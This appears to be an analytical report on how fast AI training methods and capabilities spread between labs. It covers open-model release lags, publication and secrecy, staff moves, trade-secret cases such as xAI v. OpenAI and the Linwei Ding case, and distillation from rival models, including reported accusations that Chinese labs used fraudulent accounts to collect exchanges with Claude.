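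| Open-weight models, public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |
| Open-weight models, hacking, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Open-weight models, hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, furniture assembly | Epoch AI | about 7 months |
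| Chinese models, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The average lag is longer for Chinese models than for open-weight models, partly because Meta, an American company, used to release some of the best open-weight models. Its Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024.

None of these figures measures the gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which matter most for whether one of them pulls ahead. Those three have far more computing power than most open-weight developers and probably match one another sooner than open-weight developers match them.

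### When a new kind of training appears

The lag can vary widely around its average. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest gap on record, 9.8 months, at the release of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The comparison of 17 benchmarks finds the smallest gap around the release of R1, a month later. Both findings can be right because R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with reasoning training added. R1 was about four months behind by Raschka's measure, so reasoning training may have cut the lag by almost six months.

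Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that such swings form a cycle in which a frontier lab finds a new way to train models and jumps ahead, then other labs work out what it did, copy it and close the gap. Their article, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras and scores each era's models on benchmarks from that era. They then measure how long an open model took to match the first closed model of each era.

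| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1 | R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era, but the evidence is better for a cycle than for halving. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and catching up with it took 6 months, which is 71% of the time for o1. The figure for o1 is also uncertain. It covers the time from o1-preview's release in September 2024 to the updated R1 in May 2025. On Raschka's index, the original R1 took 130 days, or 4.3 months, to match a model released the same day as o1-preview. With that figure, catching up took slightly longer in the era of agents than in the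 era of reasoning.

Matching the first model of an era is also easier than catching the current leader. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the latest era, so they would have released about three more in the 4.8 months it took to match Opus 4.5. Catch-up times can therefore fall while the average lag stays at three or four months. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes these models as in "perpetual catch-up".

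### From release dates to ideas

A lag between releases is not the same as a leakage delay. The leading lab may have had a method for months before releasing a model that uses it, and a rival that has learned the method still has to train and test its own model. If the leader holds the method for h months before release, and the rival needs b months to go from a usable method to a released model, then

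leakage delay = release lag + h − b

GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, as Cloutier and colleagues point out, so h can be as long as seven months. If h were seven months and the rival's training run took three, a release lag of four months would mean a leakage delay of eight months. If the leader instead released its model after one month and the rival needed four months to train and test its own, the same release lag would mean a leakage delay of one month.

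Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, but Anthropic didn't release Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 165 days after the announcement. In the earlier example, where automated research doubles the software level every 11 days, a leakage delay of two weeks limits the leader's advantage to 2.3x, while a delay of 165 days would allow an advantage of more than 20,000x. Even if the two-week figure is right, the full delay was longer, because OpenAI must have had the method for some time before announcing it.

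Unreleased models affect the comparison for both leaders and followers. OpenAI announced o3 almost four months before releasing it, and Alibaba publishes the weights of some models but not its best ones. A follower can also close part of a gap by training on the leader's outputs, which may raise its scores without teaching it the leader's methods. Or a follower may know the methods but lack the chips to train an equally good model.

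### Copying and independent discovery

DeepSeek may not have needed much help from OpenAI. It had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, and Cloutier and colleagues recall that every major lab was publishing research on longer thinking by mid-2024. If DeepSeek was already working on the same idea, the 69 days between o1 and its first reasoning model show how close behind it was, and are weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI's secrets leaked. Axios reported in *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) that OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples.

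In a model of rival labs, copying is a spillover, while independent discovery comes from the follower's own research effort. The distinction matters because automating research speeds up independent discovery only at the labs that automate.

Many cases fall between the two, because a lab can learn that a method works without learning how. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because many people thought running a mile in under four minutes was impossible until Roger Bannister did it in 1954.

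Suppose a lab has ten promising research directions, each takes a month to test, and only one works. If the lab tries them in random order, it will need 5.5 months on average to find it. Once a rival announces which direction worked, the lab needs one month, even if the announcement contains no technical details.

News of a success also makes expensive attempts worth funding. If an experiment costs $10 million and success would be worth $30 million, a lab that sees a 20% chance of success should not run it. If a rival's success raises that estimate to 60%, it should. OpenAI's graphs were especially helpful here because they showed that reasoning kept improving with more training. In effect, OpenAI had published the result of a large experiment, and small experiments often fail to predict such results.

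Two recent results in theoretical computer science suggest that independent discovery can be very fast. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no algorithm could solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, in less than exponential time. OpenAI released a refutation by its AI on 26 October 2026, according to The New York Times' *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal model had found the core algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release, so the model can't have copied it from that release.

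The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This conjecture, open since the late 1970s, is about which algebraic quantities a computer can calculate with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications.

Such timing would be unlikely if the two labs' successes were unrelated. If each lab were equally likely to solve a problem on any day in a two-year period, they would solve it within ten days of each other only about 3% of the time. More probably, the labs had models of similar ability and gave them the same famous problems and published mathematics to work from. But the release dates are weaker evidence than the discovery dates, because a lab with an unpublished result has good reason to release it once a rival publishes, or once it hears a rumour.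 People also notice paired discoveries more than those made by only one lab.

Independent discovery is probably slower in AI software than in mathematics. Everyone knew these two problems were open, but a lab may not know that a rival has found a better way to train models, or even which part of training it involves. Testing a training method also takes chips and data that a proof does not need. Publication made a difference even in mathematics. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's.

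### Whether replication can offset a tenfold gap in computing power

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI concludes that labs in their position probably can't make up the difference by copying methods alone. A lab that knew exactly how to reproduce a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't freed them from expensive research. Richer labs can also copy ideas from poorer ones.

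Epoch AI also cites a finding from the economics of innovation that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. If that relationship held for much larger changes, the firm would be worth only 1.6 to 2 times as much if other firms spent ten times as much on research. Epoch AI concedes that market value is not directly comparable to computing efficiency, so this is weak evidence about AI labs.

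The other arguments also have gaps. Ideas may flow both ways, but in unequal amounts. If the leader finds 90 ideas and the follower finds 10, and they share everything, the leader ends up with 11% more ideas and the follower with ten times as many. A lab may spend part of a large experiment budget checking borrowed methods. Three months of training puts a follower three months behind, but that delay alone does not widen the gap.

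R1 is the best example on the other side. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10^24 operations for R1 and 4 × 10^25 for o1, the tenfold gap in question. But the figure for o1 is a guess that assumes OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. R1 also arrived four months after o1, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a breakthrough as large as reasoning might be an exception.

The disagreement depends partly on what counts as keeping up. Suppose that a follower learns every idea at once but always has a tenth of the leader's computing power for training. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress cuts the computing power needed for a given capability tenfold each year. If the leader's training compute also grows 4.5-fold a year, its effective computing power (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows 45-fold. The follower then reaches each capability level 7.3 months after the leader. Epoch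 AI's full range for software progress runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, which would make the lag 13 months at the slowest rate and 5 months at the fastest.

This 7.3-month lag is close to the seven-month average for Chinese models, even though the calculation assumes that labs keep no secrets. The gap in computing power alone could therefore explain most of the average lag. It could also explain why the lag has stayed roughly constant, because copying keeps the follower from falling further behind, but only more chips would let it catch up. Some measured lags are shorter than 7.3 months, perhaps because the gap in training compute is smaller than the gap in total spending, or because followers train on the leader's outputs or aim at public tests.

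Faster software progress would shorten the lag caused by a given gap in chips, as long as ideas kept flowing between labs. If automated research made software progress eight times as fast everywhere and the follower still learned every idea immediately, the lag from a tenfold shortage of chips would shrink from 7.3 months to about six weeks. A two-month delay in ideas reaching the follower, which is hard to detect in today's release dates, would then hold it back more than the chip shortage.

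## Publication, staff moves and trade secrets

Release dates show when a rival had a method, but not how it got it. Its researchers may have learned it from a paper or a new hire, or worked it out themselves. A lab has more control over publication than over staff moves, because it can choose to stop publishing but can't prevent employees from resigning.

### How ideas pass between firms

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to measure how quickly information leaked to rivals. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about how the product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

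If software doubles every three months, a leading lab that keeps its secrets for a year can build up a 16x lead in capability. Rivals matched o1 quickly, which suggests that AI methods leak in less than a year. But Kokotajlo argued that leaks might not speed up along with research, since engineers would change jobs no more often than before.

A rival that learns how a product works must also develop its own version. In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) studied 48 new products and found that imitators spent on average about 65% as much as the original innovator and took about 70% as long. At that rate, a method that took one lab ten months to develop would take a rival about seven. The products included drugs and machinery, which need trials and factories, so a training method that fits in a few pages of code should be quicker to imitate, though one that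 works only after many large experiments might not be.

Distance may matter too. In *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) took American patents from 1975 and 1980 and looked up where the later patents citing them came from. Because an industry that clusters in one city would produce local citations anyway, they paired each citing patent with another of similar age and technical class that did not cite the original. After they excluded firms' citations of their own patents, the citing patents were two to six times as likely as the paired ones to come from the same metropolitan area as the original.

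Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005) repeated the comparison with finer technical classes in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*. The local effect within the United States disappeared, although inventors still cited patents from their own country more often than expected.

Patents reveal little about frontier labs, which mostly keep their training methods secret. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, about an hour's drive from Google's headquarters, and Epoch AI thinks local spillovers probably help this cluster more than labs elsewhere. If so, neighbouring labs should learn each other's secrets sooner than labs in Beijing or Hangzhou do.

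A firm can benefit from a rival's research while losing customers to that rival. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated the two effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, using data on American firms from 1981 to 2001. They measured how close two firms were in technology by their patent classes, and in products by the industries they sold in. Research by firms with similar technology raised a firm's productivity, while research by product rivals lowered its market value. An extra dollar of research capital raised the firm's own output by about 21 cents a year and total output by about 55 cents.

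Those returns measure the value of output, not software levels or months saved, so they don't transfer directly to AI labs. The distinction between the two effects still applies. Frontier labs have similar technology and products, so a lab could lose market value when a competitor releases a better model and still learn a great deal from that model. Market values are therefore a poor guide to how far ideas spread.

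*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that a firm's research produces new findings and also makes the firm better at recognising, understanding and applying other people's. This is probably the finding that carries over best to AI labs. Cohen and Levinthal tested the argument on about 1,700 business units of American manufacturers. Firms spent more on their own research in industries where useful outside knowledge came from basic science, which takes more work to apply.

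Chinese labs that borrow heavily from the frontier still spend most of their computing power on experiments, which fits this account. The account also changes an earlier calculation, in which a lab found 10 ideas a year itself, took 90 from outside, and progressed only 1.9 times as fast after raising its own output tenfold. That calculation assumed the lab could never use more than 90 outside ideas. If there are 200 useful outside ideas and the lab can now test twice as many as before, it gets 180 from outside and 100 from its own work, and progresses 2.8 times as fast. A lab with few chips or researchers gains little from papers it can't test.

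### Where the methods in early language models came from

Nearly everyone could use the ideas behind early large language models. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) listed the innovations described in a survey of the field and traced each one to the publication that first introduced it. They then read the papers on the ten publicly documented language models released before June 2023 that used the most training compute, and recorded which innovations each model used.

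These models used innovations from Google most often, even without counting DeepMind. Google's innovations included the transformer and layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network within a steady range. OpenAI's were used about a third as often and included instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Meta and DeepMind came next.

OpenAI built its models on a network design that Google had published, then trained them on more chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, nearly three times their estimate for Google's PaLM 2. Because both companies had the design, it gave neither a lasting advantage, as Romer's account of nonrival goods would predict.

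The method can detect an idea only if someone published it, and can detect the idea's use only if a developer described the model. It also gives layer normalisation the same weight as the transformer, although the transformer mattered far more. The count therefore shows that labs shared a large pool of ideas in 2023, but not how much they were already keeping to themselves.

### What labs publish now

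Frontier labs have since become much more secretive about how they train their models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains test results but omits the model's size, design and training method, and how the company assembled the data. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Its announcement of o1 was similarly selective.

The Financial Times reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (2025) that Google DeepMind had also begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. If papers were the only way ideas got out, a six-month delay would allow a 4x capability lead at the recent pace of software progress. Rivals also learn about ideas from customers, suppliers and new hires, so the real delay is probably shorter.

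The closed labs still publish a good deal about safety, interpretability and what their models can do. These papers can also help competitors, since a good test shows them what to aim for. But they rarely contain the data recipes and training details a rival would need to copy a model.

Many Chinese labs publish much more. Besides GRPO, DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention (MLA), a form of attention that needs less memory. Moonshot, a competitor, used MLA in its flagship model Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025.

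Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argues in *How open model ecosystems compound* (2026) that this openness saves the labs money. He estimates that research and development accounts for about 80% of the computing power behind a leading model, with a wide margin of error. Other labs can learn from detailed technical reports which ideas work, so they don't all have to pay for the same experiments. Closed labs can read the reports too, but if they are some months ahead, they have often learned the same things already.

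Suppose a lab would use 80 units of computing power on experiments and 20 on the final training run. If other labs' reports let it skip half of its experiments, its total falls from 100 units to 60. A leading lab that has already run three quarters of the experiments it could have skipped saves only 10 units, for a total of 90.

This convincingly explains why open developers save more from one another's papers than leaders do, but it doesn't show that they gain more capability. A leader that learns even one new method from DeepSeek can use it on far more chips, and some methods work better in larger training runs. The savings also help open labs keep up with each other, but may not bring any of them closer to the frontier.

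Open labs don't share everything either. Lambert complains that companies take open-source tools and develop better versions for internal use. In May 2026, there was no fully open recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models, which many of the best open-weight developers build. A lab can publish a model's weights and main equations while keeping private the code and routines that made the training run succeed.

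### Hiring from a rival

When labs stop publishing papers, researchers who change jobs become a more important source of ideas. In 2025, Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. In April 2026, Epoch AI still considered the results of this hiring an open question.

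Pay affects which way knowledge flows. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salary is still about twice as high, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring therefore probably spreads secrets among American labs more than it spreads them to China. Researchers also leave small American and European labs for large ones, so the large labs both gain and lose ideas when researchers change jobs.

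California law makes such moves easy. Since 1872, it has voided almost every contract that would stop someone from working for a competitor. California courts have also rejected the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains. Many other American states accept this doctrine, which lets a firm sue when a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that the employee would inevitably use the firm's secrets. In 2002, a California court held that accepting the doctrine would turn ordinary employment agreements into non-compete agreements.

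The ban may matter less than it seems to. Michigan accidentally repealed a similar ban in 1985, and Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* that inventors' movement between firms afterwards fell by about 8% relative to other states. The drop was larger for inventors with specialised skills, who more closely resemble frontier researchers.

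A strictly enforced non-compete agreement can delay a particular move by much more. According to Business Insider (2025), Google DeepMind kept some of its staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year while continuing to pay them. That is longer than most measured gaps between released models, so much of what such a researcher knows would be out of date by the time they started the new job.

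How soon a secret leaves with an employee also depends on how many people know it. Suppose 10% of a lab's researchers move to rivals each year.

| Researchers who know the secret | Average wait until one joins a rival | The same, with a 12-month non-compete |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 months | 36 months |
| 20 | 6 months | 18 months |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 13 months |

These are the waits until the secret could reach any rival. If there are four rivals, each equally likely to hire the person who leaves, the average wait for a particular rival is four times as long. The new employee might also keep quiet, as the law often requires. Still, the table shows why a lab might limit who knows its best methods, and why automated research could make secrets last longer if fewer people need to know the details.

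### What one person can carry

A researcher who changes jobs can take general skills and experience but not the old employer's files. Much of the most useful knowledge falls between these two categories.

| Knowledge | How much fits in memory | Position under California law |
|---|---|---|
| General skill in training models | Nearly all | The researcher may use it |
| Which ideas worked and which failed | A great deal | Some may be trade secrets, but use is hard to prove |
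| A training data recipe | The outline | Usually a trade secret if the lab guards it |
| Source code, datasets and model weights | Very little | Taking copies can be theft |

The information in the second row may be the most valuable to a rival with a large research team. A researcher can mention a failed experiment without leaving a file for a court to find, and might not think of it as a secret.

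But much of a lab's know-how is held by teams and may not transfer when one person moves. Harry Collins found in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no laboratory he studied had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, so some of the necessary knowledge was missing from the written sources.

Skilled people don't always perform as well after changing employers. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that when star Wall Street analysts switched firms, their performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The fall was greatest for analysts who moved alone or joined a firm with weaker capabilities. An AI researcher who depended on a lab's experiment software and on colleagues who understood its chips could also perform worse after leaving.

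Employees who leave as a group can take more knowledge with them than one person can. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company released Claude 2 two years later. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training Claude 2 took 4 × 10^24 operations, which would have made it the third-largest training run known at the time, though only a fifth the size of GPT-4's. Anthropic also had to raise money for chips, so its founders' know-how can't fully explain its progress. But the example shows that a team can rebuild much of a frontier lab's ability elsewhere within a few years.

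The objection is also weaker when the new employer is already close to the frontier. A university group that hired one OpenAI engineer would lack most of what makes the engineer's knowledge useful. Google already has the chips, the infrastructure and hundreds of experienced colleagues, and may lack only what the engineer knows. This difference in absorptive capacity implies that staff moves do more to keep the leading labs close to one another in capability than to help distant followers catch up.

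### What courts can see

Lawsuits offer a rare view of what labs consider secret. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, and according to Beck Reed Riden, its amended complaint claimed trade secrets in the source code of its Grok models as well as its training methods, chip allocation, data centre cabling and cooling, supplier prices and research plans.

According to xAI's complaint, eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. xAI accused two of the engineers of copying confidential material. It obtained a court order that kept one of them, Xuechen Li, from taking a job at OpenAI until xAI could confirm that he no longer had its files, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. The order may have prevented a leak, but it also weakened the case against OpenAI, which could hardly have used Li's knowledge because he never worked there.

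Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had described what its employees did before they left, but no wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. xAI tried again, adding that OpenAI had encouraged a recruit to discuss his earlier work. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that the judge considered questions about past work a "routine" part of hiring.

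The judge dismissed the case for good on 15 June and said it would be "futile" to continue, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). In July, xAI gave notice of an appeal, and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

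The court dismissed xAI's case before examining OpenAI's models or internal records, so the dismissal doesn't rule out that useful knowledge passed between the two companies. If anything, the ruling confirms that ideas can lawfully spread through job interviews, since an employer may ask candidates about their previous work as long as it doesn't induce them to reveal secrets.

Even a lab that got further would struggle to prove that a rival had used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused its former chief executive of taking source code to a new competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another former employee left WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction.

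The same argument would be much weaker between AI labs. DeepSeek's first reasoning model also came out within ten weeks of o1-preview, but DeepSeek may not have needed OpenAI's secrets to build it. Court records will therefore mainly show cases where someone copied files, and will miss many of the leaks that matter most to a model of rival labs.

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. While still employed by Google, he founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

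In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, and in September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

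The case shows that an employee could copy confidential files for a year, but it does not show that the files helped anyone catch up. Ding's lawyers argued that Google suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Prosecutors can win a theft case without showing that a competitor trained a better model. Google's infrastructure software would also need extensive changes to run on other chips.

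Prison sentences may deter engineers from copying files, but they do little about what people remember. Anthony Levandowski, who took files from Google's self-driving car project, was sentenced in 2020 to 18 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. He had pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts. Like Ding's conviction, the case depended on documents that investigators could trace.

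### Rumours and hints

Rumours leave even less evidence. Suppose a lab hears that a rival is close to solving a famous mathematical problem with a certain method, and soon publishes its own solution. The rival suspects the lab took the idea, but the lab truthfully denies having seen any of the rival's work.

Both labs could be right, because a hint that a method looks promising can save most of the search. The lab might also have reached the method without any hint. A computer can check that every step of the published proof is correct, but the proof doesn't show whether the lab had a hint.

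## What distillation transfers between labs

A lab can also learn from a rival that shares no information with it, as long as the rival sells access to its model. The lab sends that model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This kind of distillation can transfer much of the rival model's ability but very little knowledge of how the rival built it.

### From a rival's answers to a new model

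The lab starts by choosing questions. If it wants a better programming model, it collects programming tasks, preferably ones whose solutions a computer can check. It sends each task to the rival's model (the teacher) and saves the answer and any reasoning the teacher shows.

Some answers will be wrong or badly written, so the lab filters them. It might request several answers to each question and keep only the correct ones, a method called rejection sampling. It then fine-tunes its own model (the student), adjusting the parameters to make the student more likely to produce the teacher's answers, token by token. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 other examples, such as writing and role-play.

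Many labs continue with reinforcement learning, where the teacher can also write new problems and the tests that check the solutions, or grade answers that no program can check.

In the original, narrower sense of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", the teacher assigns 90% to Canberra and 8% to Sydney. Its written answer contains only Canberra, but the probabilities also show that Sydney is a plausible mistake, so the student learns more from each token. The teacher's owner and anyone who has downloaded its weights can get all these probabilities, but a rival that pays for access usually gets only text.

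*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes three small models trained by classic distillation on the output probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter model. Training used 1.7 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the teacher, and producing all three models took less than 12% of the teacher's training compute. Each small model also took between a tenth and half as much compute to train as comparable models that other developers had trained from scratch. Those developers used different data, so the comparison isn't controlled, and like the figure for Nvidia's Minitron, it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

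### From imitating style to copying reasoning

Early attempts to copy closed models were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often rated these models about as good as ChatGPT. But on more targeted tests, fine-tuning closed little of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that resembled the training data. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

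Their largest dataset had about 150 million tokens. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had about 4 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate, and many included long reasoning that led to an answer DeepSeek could check. The students were also much better models to begin with. Epoch AI lists the Qwen2.5 students' results on AIME, MATH (mostly easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

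| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's ability on MATH but little of it on the other two tests. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A small model can apparently learn how to work through problems more easily than it can store a lot of scientific knowledge. The base model still matters, as Gudibande and colleagues argued.

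DeepSeek trained these students on R1's written answers, the same kind of data a rival could collect from a closed model. The results are therefore more relevant to copying between labs than Epoch AI suggests in a footnote, which describes the students as products of classic distillation.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with large-scale reinforcement learning. The model reached 47% on AIME, about 26 percentage points below the distilled model of the same size. For a lab with a modest model, training on a stronger model's outputs worked much better than using the stronger model's training method.

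Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, ran a more controlled comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning raised its score on 500 mathematics problems from 62.6% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning the original model on correct answers written by the improved version achieved 95% of that gain, raising its score to 74.2%. Fine-tuning the original on its own correct answers raised its score only to 63.4%, so the improvement came from something in the better model's answers.

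This is the clearest evidence that a model's answers can transfer the benefit of a training method without transferring the method itself. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the teacher and student started as the same model and the tests closely resembled the training problems.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether distillation lets a model solve new problems or just makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. They gave each model 256 attempts at every question. A student trained only on questions the base model could already solve became more accurate, but it didn't solve more of the questions at least once, whereas DeepSeek's own distilled student did. Kim and colleagues concluded that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge. However, DeepSeek's student had also trained on far more examples, which might explain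 part of the difference.

### How much computing power distillation saves

Distillation saved the work of developing R1's reasoning, but it still required a good language model as the student. The fine-tuning itself took little compute. By the standard formula, one pass through 4 billion tokens takes a 32-billion-parameter model about 8 × 10^20 operations, or one five-thousandth of the estimate for R1's whole training. The student's original training took far more. Cloutier and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-72B trained on 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter version used as many, its original training took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, nearly as much as R1's.

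Another measure of the saving is how much more training an ordinary model would need to match a distilled one. Epoch AI finds that matching the R1 students would take several times as much training on GPQA and several orders of magnitude more on MATH. Because a result that varies so much between tests is a poor guide to general ability, Epoch AI also looks for models that did well on many benchmarks.

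Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers used distillation in part of its training. Epoch AI says it outperformed the best open models of its size with one sixth of the training tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) claims only that the model came close to Qwen 3 32B with roughly one sixth of the tokens. Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on the effect of distillation, because other parts of the training may have contributed. But the effect could be larger if the rest of Olmo 3's training was less efficient than Qwen's.

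The other case is OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. People who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. OpenAI owns the larger models, so it can use their output probabilities for distillation, which a rival usually can't.

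From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power needed several-fold while keeping about 95% of performance across a broad range of tasks, though it doubts the reduction reaches tenfold. The estimate combines savings in tokens and parameters, neither of which converts precisely into computing power. Distilled models may also do better on the benchmarks than in general use.

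In the earlier calculation, where labs shared every idea, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute was 7.3 months behind. Even if distillation made the follower's compute just three times as effective, the lag would fall to 3.8 months, and at five times it would fall to 2.2 months. Distillation could therefore explain why some open-weight models trail by only three or four months on public tests. It couldn't put a follower ahead by itself, because the follower needs a better model to copy.

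### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the labs used services that resell access. The requests concentrated on programming, using software tools and long tasks that a model does by itself. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which is useful for reinforcement learning.

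Anthropic said it had identified the labs from network addresses, payment details and other account data, some of which matched particular employees. Other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. Just Security reported that OpenAI told a US House committee that same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described further campaigns and named seven Chinese labs. The table gives both sets of counts. The last column assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Nathan Lambert.

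| Lab | When | Exchanges | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 4 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 230 billion |
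| Zhipu AI | 17 days, June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | 121 billion |

Most of these totals are larger than the 4 billion tokens used to train the R1 students. But in a long programming session, each request usually repeats the conversation so far, so the amount of distinct text is probably much smaller. Zhipu AI used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected.

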